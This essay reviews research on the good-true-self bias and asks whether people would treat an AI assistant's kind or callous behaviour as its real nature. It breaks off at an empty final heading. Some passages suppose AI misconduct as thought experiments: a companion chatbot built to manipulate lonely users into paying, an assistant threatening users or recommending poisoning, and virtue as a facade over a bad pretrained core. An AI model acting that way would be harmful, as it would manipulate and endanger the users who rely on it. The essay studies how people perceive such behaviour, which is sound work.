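# Do people take an AI's good behaviour or its bad behaviour as its true self?

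## What the good-true-self bias is and how it is measured in people

The good-true-self bias is the tendency to say that morally good traits and changes reflect who someone really is, deep down, more than bad ones do. If a parent who has neglected a child for years becomes caring, many people will say that the caring parent was there all along. If a caring parent becomes neglectful, people are less likely to say that the neglect shows who the parent really is.

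An AI assistant, such as a chatbot used for advice and office work, could take the parent's place in this example. It might once have brushed off users in distress, then answered them with patience and care after its developer fine-tuned it (trained it further to change its behaviour). The change could also go the other way and make a patient assistant callous. People might judge the assistant as they judge the parent, and say that the kindness was its real nature. They might instead think that the callousness revealed what its good manners had been hiding, or that a chatbot has no true self to reveal. Psychologists developed their measure of the bias on human cases, so any result about AI has to be compared with the human results.

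### True self and surface self

The true self is the part of someone that observers regard as who they really are, deep down. The surface self is the part that the person learned from others. Both are inside the person, so this distinction differs from the one between a person and their circumstances. For example, an addict may want the drug and also want to be sober. People tend to regard one of these desires as more authentic, even though both are the addict's own.

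None of this requires true selves to exist. *The True Self* (Strohminger, Knobe and Newman) reviews the research on this belief and concludes that the true self is a fiction. People fill it with whatever they value, and they keep believing in it even when all the evidence of someone's conduct is against it. So we can study what people believe about an assistant's true self without assuming it has one.

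### The vignette method

Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) devised the test that most later researchers borrow. Their 130 participants read twelve vignettes online. Each vignette introduces a person who is "different from you in almost every way", then describes what this person used to do and does now. The person gets morally better in four vignettes and worse in another four. The remaining four describe changes with no moral content, such as switching from one kind of computer to another or coming to prefer cats to dogs.

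Each moral vignette has one version in which a person becomes better and another in which they become worse, and each participant reads only one. For example, half the participants read about a neglectful parent who becomes caring, and the other half read about a caring parent who becomes neglectful. This stops people from comparing the two parents and evening out their answers.

Participants answer two questions after each vignette. They first choose what caused the change: the person's true self ("the deepest, most essential aspect" of their being), the person's surface self (the things they learned from society or others), or neither. They then rate, from 1 to 9, how far the person, as they now behave, is being true to the deepest aspects of their being. This rating measures how well the new behaviour fits the person's true self, which is easily confused with whether the true self caused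 the change.

Without the neutral vignettes, a researcher could see that good changes score higher than bad ones, but could not tell whether people raise their ratings for good changes or lower them for bad ones.

### The size of the bias

Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the experiment with 803 Americans. Their study was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before anyone collected data. They removed names and genders from the vignettes (a "deadbeat father" became a parent). They also added a check, asking participants how good or bad each change was, and participants agreed with the experimenters about whether each change was good or bad. Finally, they added two scales from 0 to 100, one for how far the change reflected the true self and one for how far it reflected the surface self.

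| Measure | Good change | Bad change | Neutral change | Good minus bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-self rating (1 to 9) | 6.81 | 5.23 | 5.74 | 1.58 |
| Times "true self" chosen, out of 4 | 2.72 | 2.14 | 1.46 | 0.58 |
| True-self scale (0 to 100) | 68.4 | 54.9 | 45.7 | 13.5 |
| Surface-self scale (0 to 100) | 47.4 | 47.6 | 54.3 | −0.2 |

The bias score is the mean true-self rating for good changes minus the mean rating for bad changes. Here it is 6.81 − 5.23 = 1.58 points, which is about a fifth of the scale's range and a little less than one standard deviation of participants' average ratings. This is a large effect by the standards of social psychology, though smaller than in the original 2014 study. Partial eta squared, which measures how much of the variation in ratings is associated with the type of change, was 0.22, compared with 0.33 in 2014.

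Good changes score 1.07 points above the neutral baseline (6.81 − 5.74), and bad changes score 0.51 points below it (5.74 − 5.23). About two thirds of the bias therefore comes from people rating good changes above the baseline, and about one third from rating bad changes below it.

The evidence for this discount looks weak, though, because the discount appears only on the 1 to 9 rating. In the forced choice and on the 0 to 100 scale, people attributed bad changes to the true self much more than neutral ones, such as a new taste in pets. In the parent example, 72% of participants who read about the parent improving attributed the change to the true self, as did 63% of those who read about the parent getting worse. Summarising this literature as "people think bad behaviour isn't the real person" would overstate the findings and set the wrong standard for AI.

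Whether people attribute bad changes to the surface self more than good ones depends on how they are asked. In the forced choice, they picked the surface self for 44% of the bad changes and 31% of the good ones. On the separate 0 to 100 scale, where participants could attribute a change to both selves, the surface-self scores were nearly identical for good and bad changes. People also disagreed with each other more about bad changes than about good ones (a standard deviation of 1.96 against 1.37), which suggests that the average for bad changes combines quite different views.

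### Where the bias fails, and whose values it follows

Two of the eight moral vignettes did not show the good-true-self bias in the forced choice. For the romantic partner, 63% chose the true self when the partner improved and 68% when the partner got worse, which was not a reliable difference. For the boss, the effect reversed, with 44% choosing the true self when the boss improved and 59% when the boss got worse. Participants had no doubt about the morality of either change, so ambiguity does not explain these results. On the 1 to 9 rating, the effect was in the usual direction for all eight vignettes, smallest for the boss and largest for the alcoholic.

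One possible cause is the wording of the choice. Andrew Christy, a reviewer of the replication plan whose comments appear in *Reply to decision letter reviews*, objected that the description of the surface self makes anything a person learns, by definition, no part of who they really are. A boss who becomes considerate might have learned it from somebody, and a participant who thinks so has to tick "surface self" however sincere the boss now is. This is a guess about the boss, and nobody has tested it. The objection is much stronger for an AI assistant, whose manners all come from training. Lee and Feldman kept the wording to stay close to the original, but their data give some reason to distrust it. Participants gave slightly higher true-self ratings to changes they thought society approved of, which is odd if the true self is supposed to exclude whatever comes from society.

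The observer's own politics made a large difference. In a further set of eight vignettes, four people moved towards conservative values (from atheism to religion, for instance) and four towards liberal ones (from sexism to egalitarianism, for instance). Participants rated how far something deep within the person had always been calling them to change. Liberals rated the liberal changes higher (6.11, against 4.89 for the conservative changes), and conservatives rated the conservative changes higher (6.63, against 5.57 for the liberal changes). The partial eta squared for this pattern was 0.35, compared with 0.04 in the 2014 study.

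Participants disagreed mostly about the conservative changes. Those who called themselves extremely conservative rated these changes at 7.03, and those who called themselves extremely liberal rated them at 4.34. That gap of 2.69 points is larger than the bias score. The same two groups differed by only 0.68 points on the liberal changes, some of which hardly anybody opposes, such as going from greedy to generous.

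Because people's values affect what they count as someone's true self, they don't consistently choose either considered judgement, as some philosophers do, or the urges that break through when judgement fails, as some novelists do. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes an experiment from the earlier paper that set belief against feeling. Some participants read about a man who feels distaste for homosexuality but believes on reflection that it is acceptable. Others read about a man who desires men but believes on reflection that this is wrong. When asked whether the man's belief was part of his true self, liberals tended to say yes for the accepting belief and no for the disapproving one, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. Each group tended to assign to the man's true self the part of him it agreed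 with, whether that was his belief or his feeling.

For an AI, a "good change" therefore has to mean one that the person answering considers good. Users might disagree, for example, about whether an assistant that starts refusing more requests has improved or become worse.

Lee and Feldman also asked people directly, without vignettes, to rate how good and how bad the true self is on scales from 0 to 100. The mean ratings were 71.8 for good and 27.2 for bad for the average person's true self, and 82.8 and 15.0 for their own. So people also endorse the belief as a general principle, and they see their own true self slightly more favourably. But this general belief predicted their vignette answers poorly. The highest correlation between believing that other people are good deep down and rating a good change as true to the self was 0.28, which leaves over 90% of the variation unexplained. A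 survey that only asked people whether AI is good or bad deep down would probably miss much of what the vignettes measure.

### Why moral change is the test

The vignettes use moral change because people treat morality as the core of who someone is. *The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) showed this in five experiments. In one of them, participants read about Jim, who needs a partial brain transplant after a car crash, and then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they disagreed that the patient was still Jim. The mean rating was 2.3 when his mind was unchanged, 3.7 when he lost his memories, 3.7 when he lost all his desires, and 4.8 when he lost his moral conscience.

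The pattern also held in more realistic settings. Participants imagined meeting a friend after forty years and rated how much various changes would alter the friend's true self, from 0 to 100%. Moral changes, such as becoming cruel, averaged 62%, personality changes 45%, and memory changes, such as forgetting one's childhood, 36%.

Jim's case calls for a persistence judgement, which is about whether someone is still the same individual after a change, not whether the change reveals their true self. Critics doubt that the experiments measure even persistence. In *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I*, Everett, Skorburg and Livingston discuss Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom's objection that participants mean only that Jim is very unlike his old self, not that he is literally a different person. Everett and colleagues reply with experiments in which people felt weaker obligations to a partner who had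 lost their moral conscience than to one who had lost their memories, which would be strange if only resemblance had changed. This seems to me only a partial answer, since people may feel they owe less to someone who has turned cruel even if they think it is still the same person.

### Bad, but good deep down

A character judgement is about how good or bad someone is, or how they will act. It can be negative even when the judgement of that person's true self is positive. Strohminger and colleagues write that people readily call others bad and attribute bad motives to them, but resist calling them bad deep down.

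The best evidence that people judge someone's true self separately from how they expect that person to behave comes from *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self in Misanthropes*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues. In the study, 280 Americans completed a questionnaire about their faith in other people and read vignettes from the 2014 set. Some participants predicted whether the person in the vignette would slip back into the old behaviour, while others rated whether the new behaviour was true to the person's deepest self. The more misanthropic participants were, the more they expected a reformed character to go bad again, but their misanthropy made no detectable difference to the true-self ratings. Even the most misanthropic rated improvements at 5.92 and deteriorations at 4.10, a bias score of 1.82. That comparison rests on about forty people, so the exact figure is unreliable, but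 it gives no sign that misanthropy reduces the bias.

One of these two judgements can even be negative while the other is positive. Another reviewer of the replication plan, Cillian McHugh, pointed out in *Reply to decision letter reviews* that people need fewer bad acts to decide that someone's character has worsened than good acts to decide that it has improved. McHugh thought this might undermine the whole true-self account, but it does so only if judging that someone's character has changed is the same as judging their true self. Somebody can decide after two missed birthdays that a father has become a bad father, and still think that the good father is the real one. Evidence that people distrust an AI, or expect it to misbehave, is therefore not yet evidence about what they think it is deep down.

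De Freitas and colleagues also ran the full set of vignettes in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. Americans gave good changes the highest ratings, but the gap between good and bad changes did not differ reliably among the four countries. De Freitas and colleagues prefer to explain this stability by psychological essentialism, the belief that a thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is and explains how it behaves. On this view, belief in a true self is essentialism applied to a person, and people apply it to nations and rock bands too. As far as Strohminger and colleagues knew, the only manipulation that had removed the bias was telling participants that the person was bad deep down. Even then, participants believed in the bad true self less firmly than people who are told nothing believe in a good one.

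### Three possible results for AI

Mind perception is the extent to which people credit something with agency (planning and acting) and experience (feeling). Some of Lee and Feldman's participants, and one of their reviewers, complained that the vignettes never mention a mind behind the behaviour. This probably matters little when the vignette is about a parent, because readers will assume a parent has a mind. But they may credit an AI assistant with only part of a mind, perhaps the capacity to plan but not to feel, and it is unclear how much of a mind something needs before people will think it has a true self.

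The bias score for an AI comes from the same subtraction as the score for a parent, and it has three possible results. Transfer is a positive score, which means people think good changes reveal more of the AI's real nature than bad changes do, as they think about humans. Inversion is a negative score, which means they think bad changes reveal more. Attenuation is a score near zero, because they think neither kind of change reveals much.

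Whether the bias transfers depends on the sign of the score, so a score of 0.5 would still count as transfer, though much weaker than the 1.58 for people. A score near zero is ambiguous. Ratings of 3 for both good and bad changes would mean that people see little of the assistant's nature in either, which is attenuation. Ratings of 7 for both would also give a score of zero, but would mean that people think both changes reveal a great deal.

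## The case that the bias extends to AI

People treat the good features of bands, nations and scientific papers as more essential than the bad ones, much as they do with other people. The main argument that the bias extends to AI is that a scientific paper has no mind, so an AI assistant's lack of a human mind is not enough to rule the bias out. This is an argument by analogy, since none of the experiments involved an AI, and its strength depends on why people have the bias.

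### Bands, nations and physics papers

De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, in *Normative judgments and individual essence* (2017), report four studies of things that are not people. In Study 1, 234 online participants each read about a band, a physics paper, a nation, a university or a conference that got better or worse. In the nation story, most regions at first teach people to speak their minds, while a few teach them to discriminate against anyone different. Over the years, some regions change their policies until most teach discrimination. Other participants read the same story in reverse. The physics paper changes because its author spends five hours editing it, which is probably the closest of the five to a developer fine-tuning a model.

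Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the thing was no longer really the same. Agreement averaged 5.67 after deterioration and 4.99 after improvement (partial eta squared 0.079), and it was higher after deterioration in all five cases. The gap of 0.68 points is 11% of the scale's range. The bias score for people covers about twice that share of its scale, though the two questions differ. Both averages are well above the midpoint of 4, so participants thought that a shallow band that starts writing moving songs had changed, rather than been good all along, but that it had changed less than a good band that sells out.

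In the vignettes, both the good and the bad features were intentional. An earlier version, described in *The good ship Theseus* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2014), did not always make this clear and was vaguer about how much of the thing had changed. The gap in that version was larger, at 0.98 points. Perhaps some participants assumed that the makers intended only the good features. People could easily assume the same about an AI, since companies advertise a chatbot's kindness and apologise for its callousness.

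Study 2 tested whether political views affected these judgments. In its scenarios, a scout club either made lessons about being a good Christian compulsory on almost all its trips or dropped them from almost all, and a technology conference turned to either climate change or military defence. Liberals were more likely to say that the group had lost its identity when it became more conservative, and conservatives when it became more liberal. The correlations were about 0.25, so political views accounted for only about 6% of the variation in answers, but their direction is what we would expect if people count whatever they value as essential.

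To test whether beliefs about essence explained the effect, De Freitas and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 216 new participants and added two statements to rate. The first was that the thing still belonged to its category, for example that Bellshore was still a country. Nearly everyone agreed, whether it had improved or deteriorated. The second was that it no longer reflected the true essence of the original. Agreement with this was 5.36 after deterioration and 3.73 after improvement. In the statistical analysis, the essence ratings helped account for the difference in identity ratings, and the category ratings did not. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because participants rated the essence statement after the identity one, and "not the same country" and "no longer reflects its true essence" mean nearly the same thing.

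Study 4 addresses that problem by changing what participants believed about the essence while keeping the rest of the story the same. Its 640 participants read about an institute in Nazi Germany that taught both academic subjects and Nazi ideology. Half read that its real essence was the academic teaching and that the ideology was "just a thin veneer". The other half read the opposite. A new rector then dropped either the academic courses (deterioration) or the ideological ones (improvement). When the essence was good, agreement that the old institute had gone was 6.00 after deterioration and 4.45 after improvement. When the essence was bad, the pattern reversed, with 4.04 after deterioration and 5.46 after improvement. This counts against the idea that people say "it's not the same any more" merely to express disapproval, since they also said it about an institute that had stopped teaching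 Nazi ideology.

A pilot of the same experiment, reported in full in *The good ship Theseus*, worked less well. Some participants learned that a band was superficial at its core and cared only about money and fame. They agreed slightly more that the band had lost its identity after it improved than after it deteriorated (5.61 against 5.32), but the difference was not reliable (p = 0.143). De Freitas and colleagues think people's default belief in good essences worked against the instruction, and that the band should have been described as worse. The ratings fit this explanation. On a scale where 1 meant fundamentally bad, participants rated the superficial band's essence 2.57 and the Nazi institute's 1.86. If people think about AI in the same way, a mild suspicion that chatbots are shallow or commercial would shrink the bias score without turning it negative. A negative score would require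 a belief that something is badly wrong with chatbots at their core.

The bias does not seem to require that a thing resemble a person. Another 64 participants rated how similar each of the five things is to a person, and the bias was weaker for the things rated more similar. The correlation was −0.98 in the data from Study 1 and an unreliable −0.75 in Study 3. Five data points are too few to show that human likeness weakens the bias. But if the bias does not require human likeness, it is more likely to extend to AI, because *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people credit AI systems with low to moderate agency and little experience.

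One weakness in this analogy is that bands, nations, universities and conferences consist of people, and a person wrote the paper. Participants who thought a band was good at its core may have been thinking about the musicians. People also develop AIs, but a user talking to a chatbot may not be thinking about its developers.

### Cynics and outsiders

Even if people show this bias toward bands and papers, they might not show it toward AI, because they distrust AI or see it as an outsider. Research on how people judge each other gives some reason to doubt this.

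Misanthropes have the bias too. De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues found it in them even without asking about a true self. Some participants read about a hired killer who decides to quit but kills again for the money. Others read about one who decides to carry on but then feels that killing is wrong and looks for other work. Both men go against their own decision, but people see much more weakness of will in the man who kills again, apparently because they identify him with the part of himself that wanted to stop. The most misanthropic participants showed the same pattern, with a gap of almost four points on a seven-point scale. That group had only about thirty people, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

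The bias also does not seem to depend on a Western idea of the self as private and independent. De Freitas and colleagues asked participants in four countries to complete twenty sentences beginning "I am". Americans described themselves most in terms of their own traits, and Russians most in terms of relationships and groups, yet their bias scores were similar. The samples from Russia, Colombia and Singapore all came from universities. In *'True self' Journal Club*, Strohminger describes the belief as robust across cultures but does not call it universal, and accepts that rural populations might differ.

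The evidence about outsiders comes from De Freitas and Cikara (2018), as reported in Pacific Standard's *Belief in a Noble 'True Self' May Help Heal Our Divisions*. In their first experiment, two months after the San Bernardino shootings, 613 Americans read about men with either Arab or traditionally American names and judged the two groups to have equally good true selves. In a second experiment, thinking about true selves reduced participants' preference for their own group, partly because they came to think less highly of it. In a third, participants divided a 50-cent bonus between the American Red Cross and the Syrian Arab Red Crescent, and gave the Syrian charity more if they had first answered a question about true selves.

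De Freitas and colleagues note that people often see a bad essence in a category, such as Arab immigrants, but a good one in an individual member of it. Similarly, someone who tells a pollster that AI is sinister might still think the assistant they use every day is good deep down. But they would have to think of the assistant as an individual, which is less natural for a program that talks to millions of people at once than for a person.

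The outsiders in these experiments are all human, so the results remove one reason to expect AI to be an exception, but not others. Strohminger suggests that people might see psychopaths, groups they loathe, and the demons of folklore as having a naturally bad true self. De Freitas and colleagues suggest concentration camps and terrorist groups. For people who think of AI as a monster, demons may be a better comparison than foreigners. Strohminger expects people to assume that even spirits have a good true self, because they assume this of nations and papers, but gives no data on spirits.

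### Why people might have the bias

The bias may exist because believing the best of others helps people cooperate. De Freitas and colleagues object that nobody needs to cooperate with a scientific paper. That is true, but nations and universities do depend on people's cooperation, and a habit that developed for dealing with people could extend to the things they make. If the bias exists to help cooperation, it should be strongest for AI systems that people work with or confide in, and weak for a spam filter. Strohminger and colleagues similarly guess that people think about a romantic partner's true self but are less likely to do so in relationships based on exchange. A user who regards a chatbot as a paid service may therefore never consider its true self.

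De Freitas and colleagues prefer a different explanation. They suggest that people automatically apply their own values when working out what a thing is at its core, and so conclude that the core is whatever they think is good about it. This explanation doesn't require the thing to have a mind or the observer to want to get along with it. It predicts that the bias will extend to any AI, as long as the observer approves of the change.

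However, the good qualities that people see as part of something's true self need not be moral. For a physics paper, the quality was sound reasoning, and for a band, it was moving songs. People may value accuracy in an AI more than kindness. If they do, they would be more likely to think an assistant had revealed its true self when it stopped making things up than when it became gentler with upset users. A study that tested only moral changes, like those in the vignettes about people, could then find a score near zero and conclude that the bias is weaker for AI, even though people showed it for accuracy.

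Psychological essentialism is the most popular explanation, and it has some experimental support. In *Why Do People Believe in a "True Self"?* (2019), Christy, Schlegel and Cimpian report eight studies that link belief in a true self to essentialist thinking. When they changed participants' essentialist beliefs about subjects unrelated to the self, belief in true selves changed too. But these studies tested whether people believe true selves exist, not whether they believe true selves are good. Christy made this point in a Peer Community In review and asked Lee and Feldman not to cite the work as evidence about the belief that true selves are good.

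This limits what essentialism can predict about AI. Someone who thinks a hidden nature explains a chatbot's behaviour should have firm views about which version of it is the real one, but could just as well believe that nature is dangerous as good. Evidence that people essentialise AI would therefore count against attenuation, but would not help decide between transfer and inversion.

### Still the same, or true to itself

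The studies of bands and nations mostly measured persistence judgements, while the bias score uses true-self ratings. *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019) explains the connection. If people assume that everyone has a good essence, they will see someone who becomes more moral as moving closer to that essence, and so as less changed than someone who becomes less moral. Belief in a good true self therefore predicts the pattern in persistence judgements, but inferring the belief from the pattern is less secure, because other beliefs could also produce it.

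The essence ratings from Study 3 are a better guide, because asking whether Bellshore still reflects its true essence is close to asking whether a person is being true to the deepest part of themselves. The gap there was 1.63 points on a seven-point scale, or 27% of the range, compared with 20% for Lee and Feldman's ratings of people. The wording differs too much to conclude that the bias is stronger for nations than for parents, but the effect for things that are not people does not look small on the measure closest to the true self. Anyone who wants to rule out the bias extending to AI has to explain why AI would be an exception.

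### Goodness or purpose

One possible reason is that people judge a thing's true self by its purpose rather than its goodness. De Freitas and colleagues suspected that the effect arises only for things that seem to have a purpose. Perhaps people think that bands are for making meaningful music, papers are for adding to knowledge, and even human beings are for being good. Rose, Schaffer and Tobia tested this suspicion in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments* and concluded that purpose explains the effect. Rose had already found that people will say a rock has survived being ground to powder if it still serves its purpose of feeding micro-organisms.

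Rose and colleagues varied goodness and purpose separately. In their version of the Nazi-era institute, the new rector either keeps it teaching but switches entirely to academic subjects or entirely to Nazi ideology, or abolishes teaching and turns it into a Jewish aid organisation, a moral improvement, or a chemical weapons laboratory. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the old institute still existed. The average was 4.24 when it kept its purpose and 2.75 when it lost it, a much bigger difference than between improvement (3.83) and deterioration (3.15). The results for a band were similar. For a physics paper and a hedge trimmer, getting better or worse made no reliable difference.

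That last result seems to count against the bias extending to AI, because an AI assistant seems more like a tool than a band, but the averages may hide an effect. Half the participants had read that the thing was bad at its core, and in De Freitas and colleagues' institute experiment that information reversed the pattern. If we pool the two halves of that experiment, average agreement that the institute had gone is 5.02 after deterioration and 4.96 after improvement, so two large, opposite effects nearly cancel out. Something similar may have happened with the paper and the trimmer. The paper also showed the usual asymmetry when Rose and colleagues asked about its essence.

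Rose and colleagues' better evidence comes from a second set of studies, in which everyone who read about a given thing got the same description of its core. An algorithm then searched for the causal diagram that best fitted the answers. In all four cases, the diagram had an arrow to judgements of persistence from judgements of purpose, but none from judgements of goodness. Goodness mattered only indirectly, and only for the university and the paper, which had good cores. Participants who thought well of the new version were more likely to think it fitted the thing's purpose, and so to think the thing had survived. These studies left out the question about essence, so the diagrams cannot show whether purpose competes with essence or is simply what people mean by a thing's essence.

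The two accounts agree for most things, because people assume that purposes are good. In all four cases, participants thought that improvements fitted the thing's purpose better than deteriorations did. The accounts differ when a thing has a bad purpose. Rose and colleagues give a weapon and a malevolent spirit as examples, and predict that the usual effect would reverse for them.

An AI could serve as a test case just as well as a spirit. Suppose a company builds a companion chatbot to keep lonely users paying, and later fine-tunes it to encourage them to see their friends. If people project their own values, they should say that the kinder chatbot is the real one. If they go by the purpose it was built for, they should say that the manipulative chatbot was the real one, and the bias score will be negative. The table shows what each account predicts for this chatbot and for an ordinary assistant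 that a company builds to be helpful.

| Explanation of the bias | Score for an AI built to help | Score for an AI built to manipulate |
|---|---|---|
| People project their own values | Positive | Positive |
| People assume essences are good | Positive | Positive, unless they already think its core is bad |
| The belief helps people cooperate | Positive, mainly for AI they work with or confide in | Near zero, as trusting it brings no benefit |
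| People track purpose | Positive | Negative |

Every account in the table predicts transfer for the helpful assistant, so a study of helpful assistants could not distinguish between them. A better test, without building a manipulator, would use an assistant that becomes more principled and less useful, for example one that a company built to write advertisements and that starts refusing to write misleading ones. Participants who approve of the refusals should say that its true nature has emerged if they are projecting their values, and that it has departed from its true nature if they are judging it by its purpose.

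The purpose account also needs to specify whose purpose counts. In the institute experiment, the rector had full authority to abolish teaching, yet participants thought that abolishing it departed from the institute's true purpose (an average of 2.76, where 7 meant a definite fit). By analogy, a company probably could not give its manipulative chatbot a new purpose just by fine-tuning it.

People may not agree on the original purpose either. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the public. One respondent compared it to a fairy godmother, there to help with whatever you need, and another to a thief "created to steal jobs". Only about 0.5% of the answers compared AI to a thief, but the question did not ask what AI is for. Many people who would never call it a thief may believe that companies make chatbots friendly to hold their attention. If people do base their judgments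 on purpose, those users should give a negative score even to an assistant whose developer meant it to help.

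## The case that people read AI virtue as a facade

Companies train their chatbots to be patient and kind, and they earn more when users like the result. People who know this have a reason to think the kindness is put on. The facade reading is the belief that good conduct hides a bad disposition. Someone who holds it about AI would say that a kind assistant that turns callous has shown its real nature, and that a callous assistant that turns kind has learned to hide it. Their bias score would be negative, which is called inversion.

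The argument for inversion starts with how companies make chatbots. They first train a language model to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing of every moral quality (pretraining), then fine-tune it to answer politely and refuse dangerous requests. An assistant's manners are therefore an almost perfect example of a surface self, learned from others. If the assistant threatens a user, nobody at the company seems to have taught it to do so, and the threat looks like something left over from pretraining that fine-tuning failed to cover up.

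But human manners are learned too. Parents teach children to share, and shops pay their staff to smile. Yet in Lee and Feldman's forced choice, people judging other people attributed bad changes to the surface self more often than good changes. To judge AI the opposite way, people need some further reason to think that whatever lies under the training is bad.

### Kindness for profit

One candidate is the profit motive, because people can think worse of a good deed done for money than of plain money-making. In *The tainted altruism effect*, Alcala, Johnson and colleagues (2022) repeated two earlier experiments with 501 Americans, recruited to match the country's population in age, sex and ethnicity. Some participants read about Frank Mulberry, a department store owner who gives several million dollars to a children's hospital because the publicity will bring in customers. Others read that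 he spends the money on advertising for the same reason. They rated, from 1 to 9, how ethical he was, how much they liked him and how much they approved of his behaviour. The average was 5.28 for the donor and 6.76 for the advertiser, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations.

Participants also rated the donor as more deceptive (5.06 against 3.36), which may explain the result. A donation can pass for generosity, whereas an advertisement's purpose is obvious. A chatbot's kindness can hide a commercial motive in the same way a donation can. Someone who gets a gentle answer from a companion app with a monthly fee may feel more manipulated than someone who sees advertisements beside search results.

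The effect depends on what people compare the donation with. Two other groups read the same stories with a reminder of what else Mulberry could have done. The donor's rating rose to 6.56 when participants read that he could have bought advertising instead, with nothing going to charity. This reminder did less to remove suspicion of deceit, since participants still rated his deceptiveness at 4.34. The advertiser's rating fell to 5.58 when participants read that he could have donated the money. Users might likewise resent a chatbot's warmth if they compare it with a friend's, but appreciate it if they compare it with a cold chatbot at the same price.

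In the second experiment, participants imagined hiring a fundraiser whose firm keeps a share of what it raises. Those hiring for a charity rated him less moral (5.16) than those hiring for a corporation did (5.74), although both groups thought his work equally beneficial. The charity group was also willing to give up more money to avoid using him. Since he made a profit in both cases, profit alone cannot explain the difference. The combination of profit and a good cause seems to put people off, so an AI sold as a caring companion should attract more suspicion than one sold for writing code.

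Observers also see good acts as less virtuous when other people can watch them, according to *Virtue Discounting*, which examines the wish to look good as one of the motives that observers suspect. This may apply to chatbots, since they have an audience for nearly everything they write.

However, these are character judgements, and Mulberry chose to profit from his own donation, whereas a chatbot doesn't collect the subscription fee. People may suspect the company but not the chatbot, just as someone can think a private hospital is greedy and its nurses are kind.

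### What one bad act is worth

Even people who don't suspect anyone's motives have a reason to give bad acts more weight. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* describes the psychologist Glenn Reeder's explanation, which is that warm and cold people both behave warmly at times, but warm people avoid behaving coldly. Cold behaviour is therefore stronger evidence than warm behaviour about which kind of person someone is.

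An example with invented numbers shows how much more a bad conversation can count than a good one. Suppose a chatbot is either sincere or a pretender. A sincere one behaves well in 99% of its conversations, and a pretender behaves well in 95% of them to keep up the pretence. A good conversation is 0.99 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.04 times as likely to come from a sincere chatbot, so it multiplies the odds of sincerity by about 1.04. A bad conversation is 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 times as likely to come from a pretender, so it divides those odds by 5. It takes about 39 good conversations to make up for one bad one.

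This reasoning involves no bias, and the same arithmetic applies to parents and bosses. In the long run, it also favours sincere chatbots. Starting from even odds, a sincere chatbot with a typical record of 99 good conversations and one bad one ends up with odds of about 12 to 1 that it is sincere. A pretender with a typical record of 95 good and five bad ends up with odds of about 62 to 1 against. But hardly anyone sees a typical record. Someone who has never used the chatbot but has seen three alarming screenshots of it would put the odds at 125 to 1 against, unless they take into account that people rarely post ordinary conversations.

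The starting odds also matter a great deal. Someone who starts at even odds should be 83% sure after one bad conversation that the chatbot is a pretender. Someone who starts out thinking that only one chatbot in a hundred is a pretender should be about 5% sure. Most people probably start nearer to one in a hundred when they judge a parent. The same bad act carries equal weight as evidence against a parent or a chatbot, so if people judge the chatbot more harshly, the likely cause is whatever made them suspicious beforehand, such as the profit motive.

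Whether people do reason this way is also less certain than whether they should. *Judgments of warmth and competence in a computerized paradigm* found little evidence of the asymmetries that Reeder's account predicts. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* found that, for moderate behaviour, people expect a moral person to act out of character more than they expect an immoral person to. If fair people are often slightly unfair, slight unfairness is weak evidence of bad character. The asymmetry should therefore be clearest for extreme acts. People would think only a little worse of a chatbot for being curt with a user, but much worse of one that recommended poisoning a relative. Only experiments on praise and blame for AI can show whether they do.

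### Quick to see decline, slow to see improvement

People also notice moral decline sooner than moral improvement. Chicago Booth's *The moral tipping point* describes a series of experiments on this that Nadav Klein and Ed O'Brien published in 2016. In one, participants read about Barbara, an office worker who sometimes holds the door for colleagues or compliments them, and at other times cuts in line or gossips. They imagined her starting to behave better or worse, and the researchers recorded how many weeks she had to keep it up before participants thought she had morally changed. Participants thought she had changed for the worse after a few bad acts but for the better only after many good ones, and they gave her no extra credit for merely ceasing to be mean.

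Chatbots would do badly by this standard. Developers replace them often, so a model may be gone before its users have seen enough to believe it has improved. Many of the improvements are also the kind that got Barbara no credit, such as no longer insulting people.

But this finding supports inversion less than it first appears. The true-self vignettes state outright that someone has changed, so they skip the stage at which people are slow to recognise improvement. Barbara's colleagues may take months to accept that she has become kind, and may then decide that she was kind all along. Users could be just as slow to notice that an assistant has become gentler without thinking that the gentleness is fake.

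Bad impressions may also be less firm than Barbara's case suggests. *A Social Inference Model of Idealization and Devaluation* discusses experiments in which participants watched two agents decide whether to take money for giving a third person painful electric shocks. One agent took the money more readily than the other. Participants revised their predictions about that agent faster and were less certain of its moral character. They seem to have been wary of it, and someone who is only wary of a chatbot has not yet concluded that it is bad deep down.

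### Bad at the core

To read an AI's virtue as a facade, people must believe that it is bad in essence, and they do sometimes believe this about other people. *The Development and Consequences of Moral Essentialism* (Heiphetz, 2020) reviews evidence that people usually see goodness as more essential than badness. For example, four- and five-year-olds expected a heart transplant to pass on niceness more than meanness. The main exception is how people see those who have been in trouble with the law. When researchers asked what a prison is, six- to eight-year-olds talked about a place for bad people, while adults mostly talked about people who had committed crimes. Even so, some adults agreed with statements such as "criminals are born, not made". Heiphetz suggests that people might also see badness as more essential when it is extreme, but cites no direct test of this.

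Two other findings in the review suggest how people could come to think of AI this way. Children who heard general statements about an invented group, such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", came to see its traits as more essential than children who heard about a single Zarpie. People often talk about AI in general terms too, and "AI lies" is a far more common complaint than one about a specific lie by a specific version of a model. In the other finding, children who heard about a baby born to one mother and raised by another expected it to grow up with the birth mother's moral traits. Anyone who thinks of pretraining as an AI's birth and fine-tuning as its upbringing could similarly expect the raw model's nature to prevail.

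Still, few people see their chatbot as a criminal. If most users think, at worst, that it is nice because niceness is profitable, then it resembles the money-minded band more than the Nazi institute, and the users' bias scores should be near zero.

### The monster behind the mask

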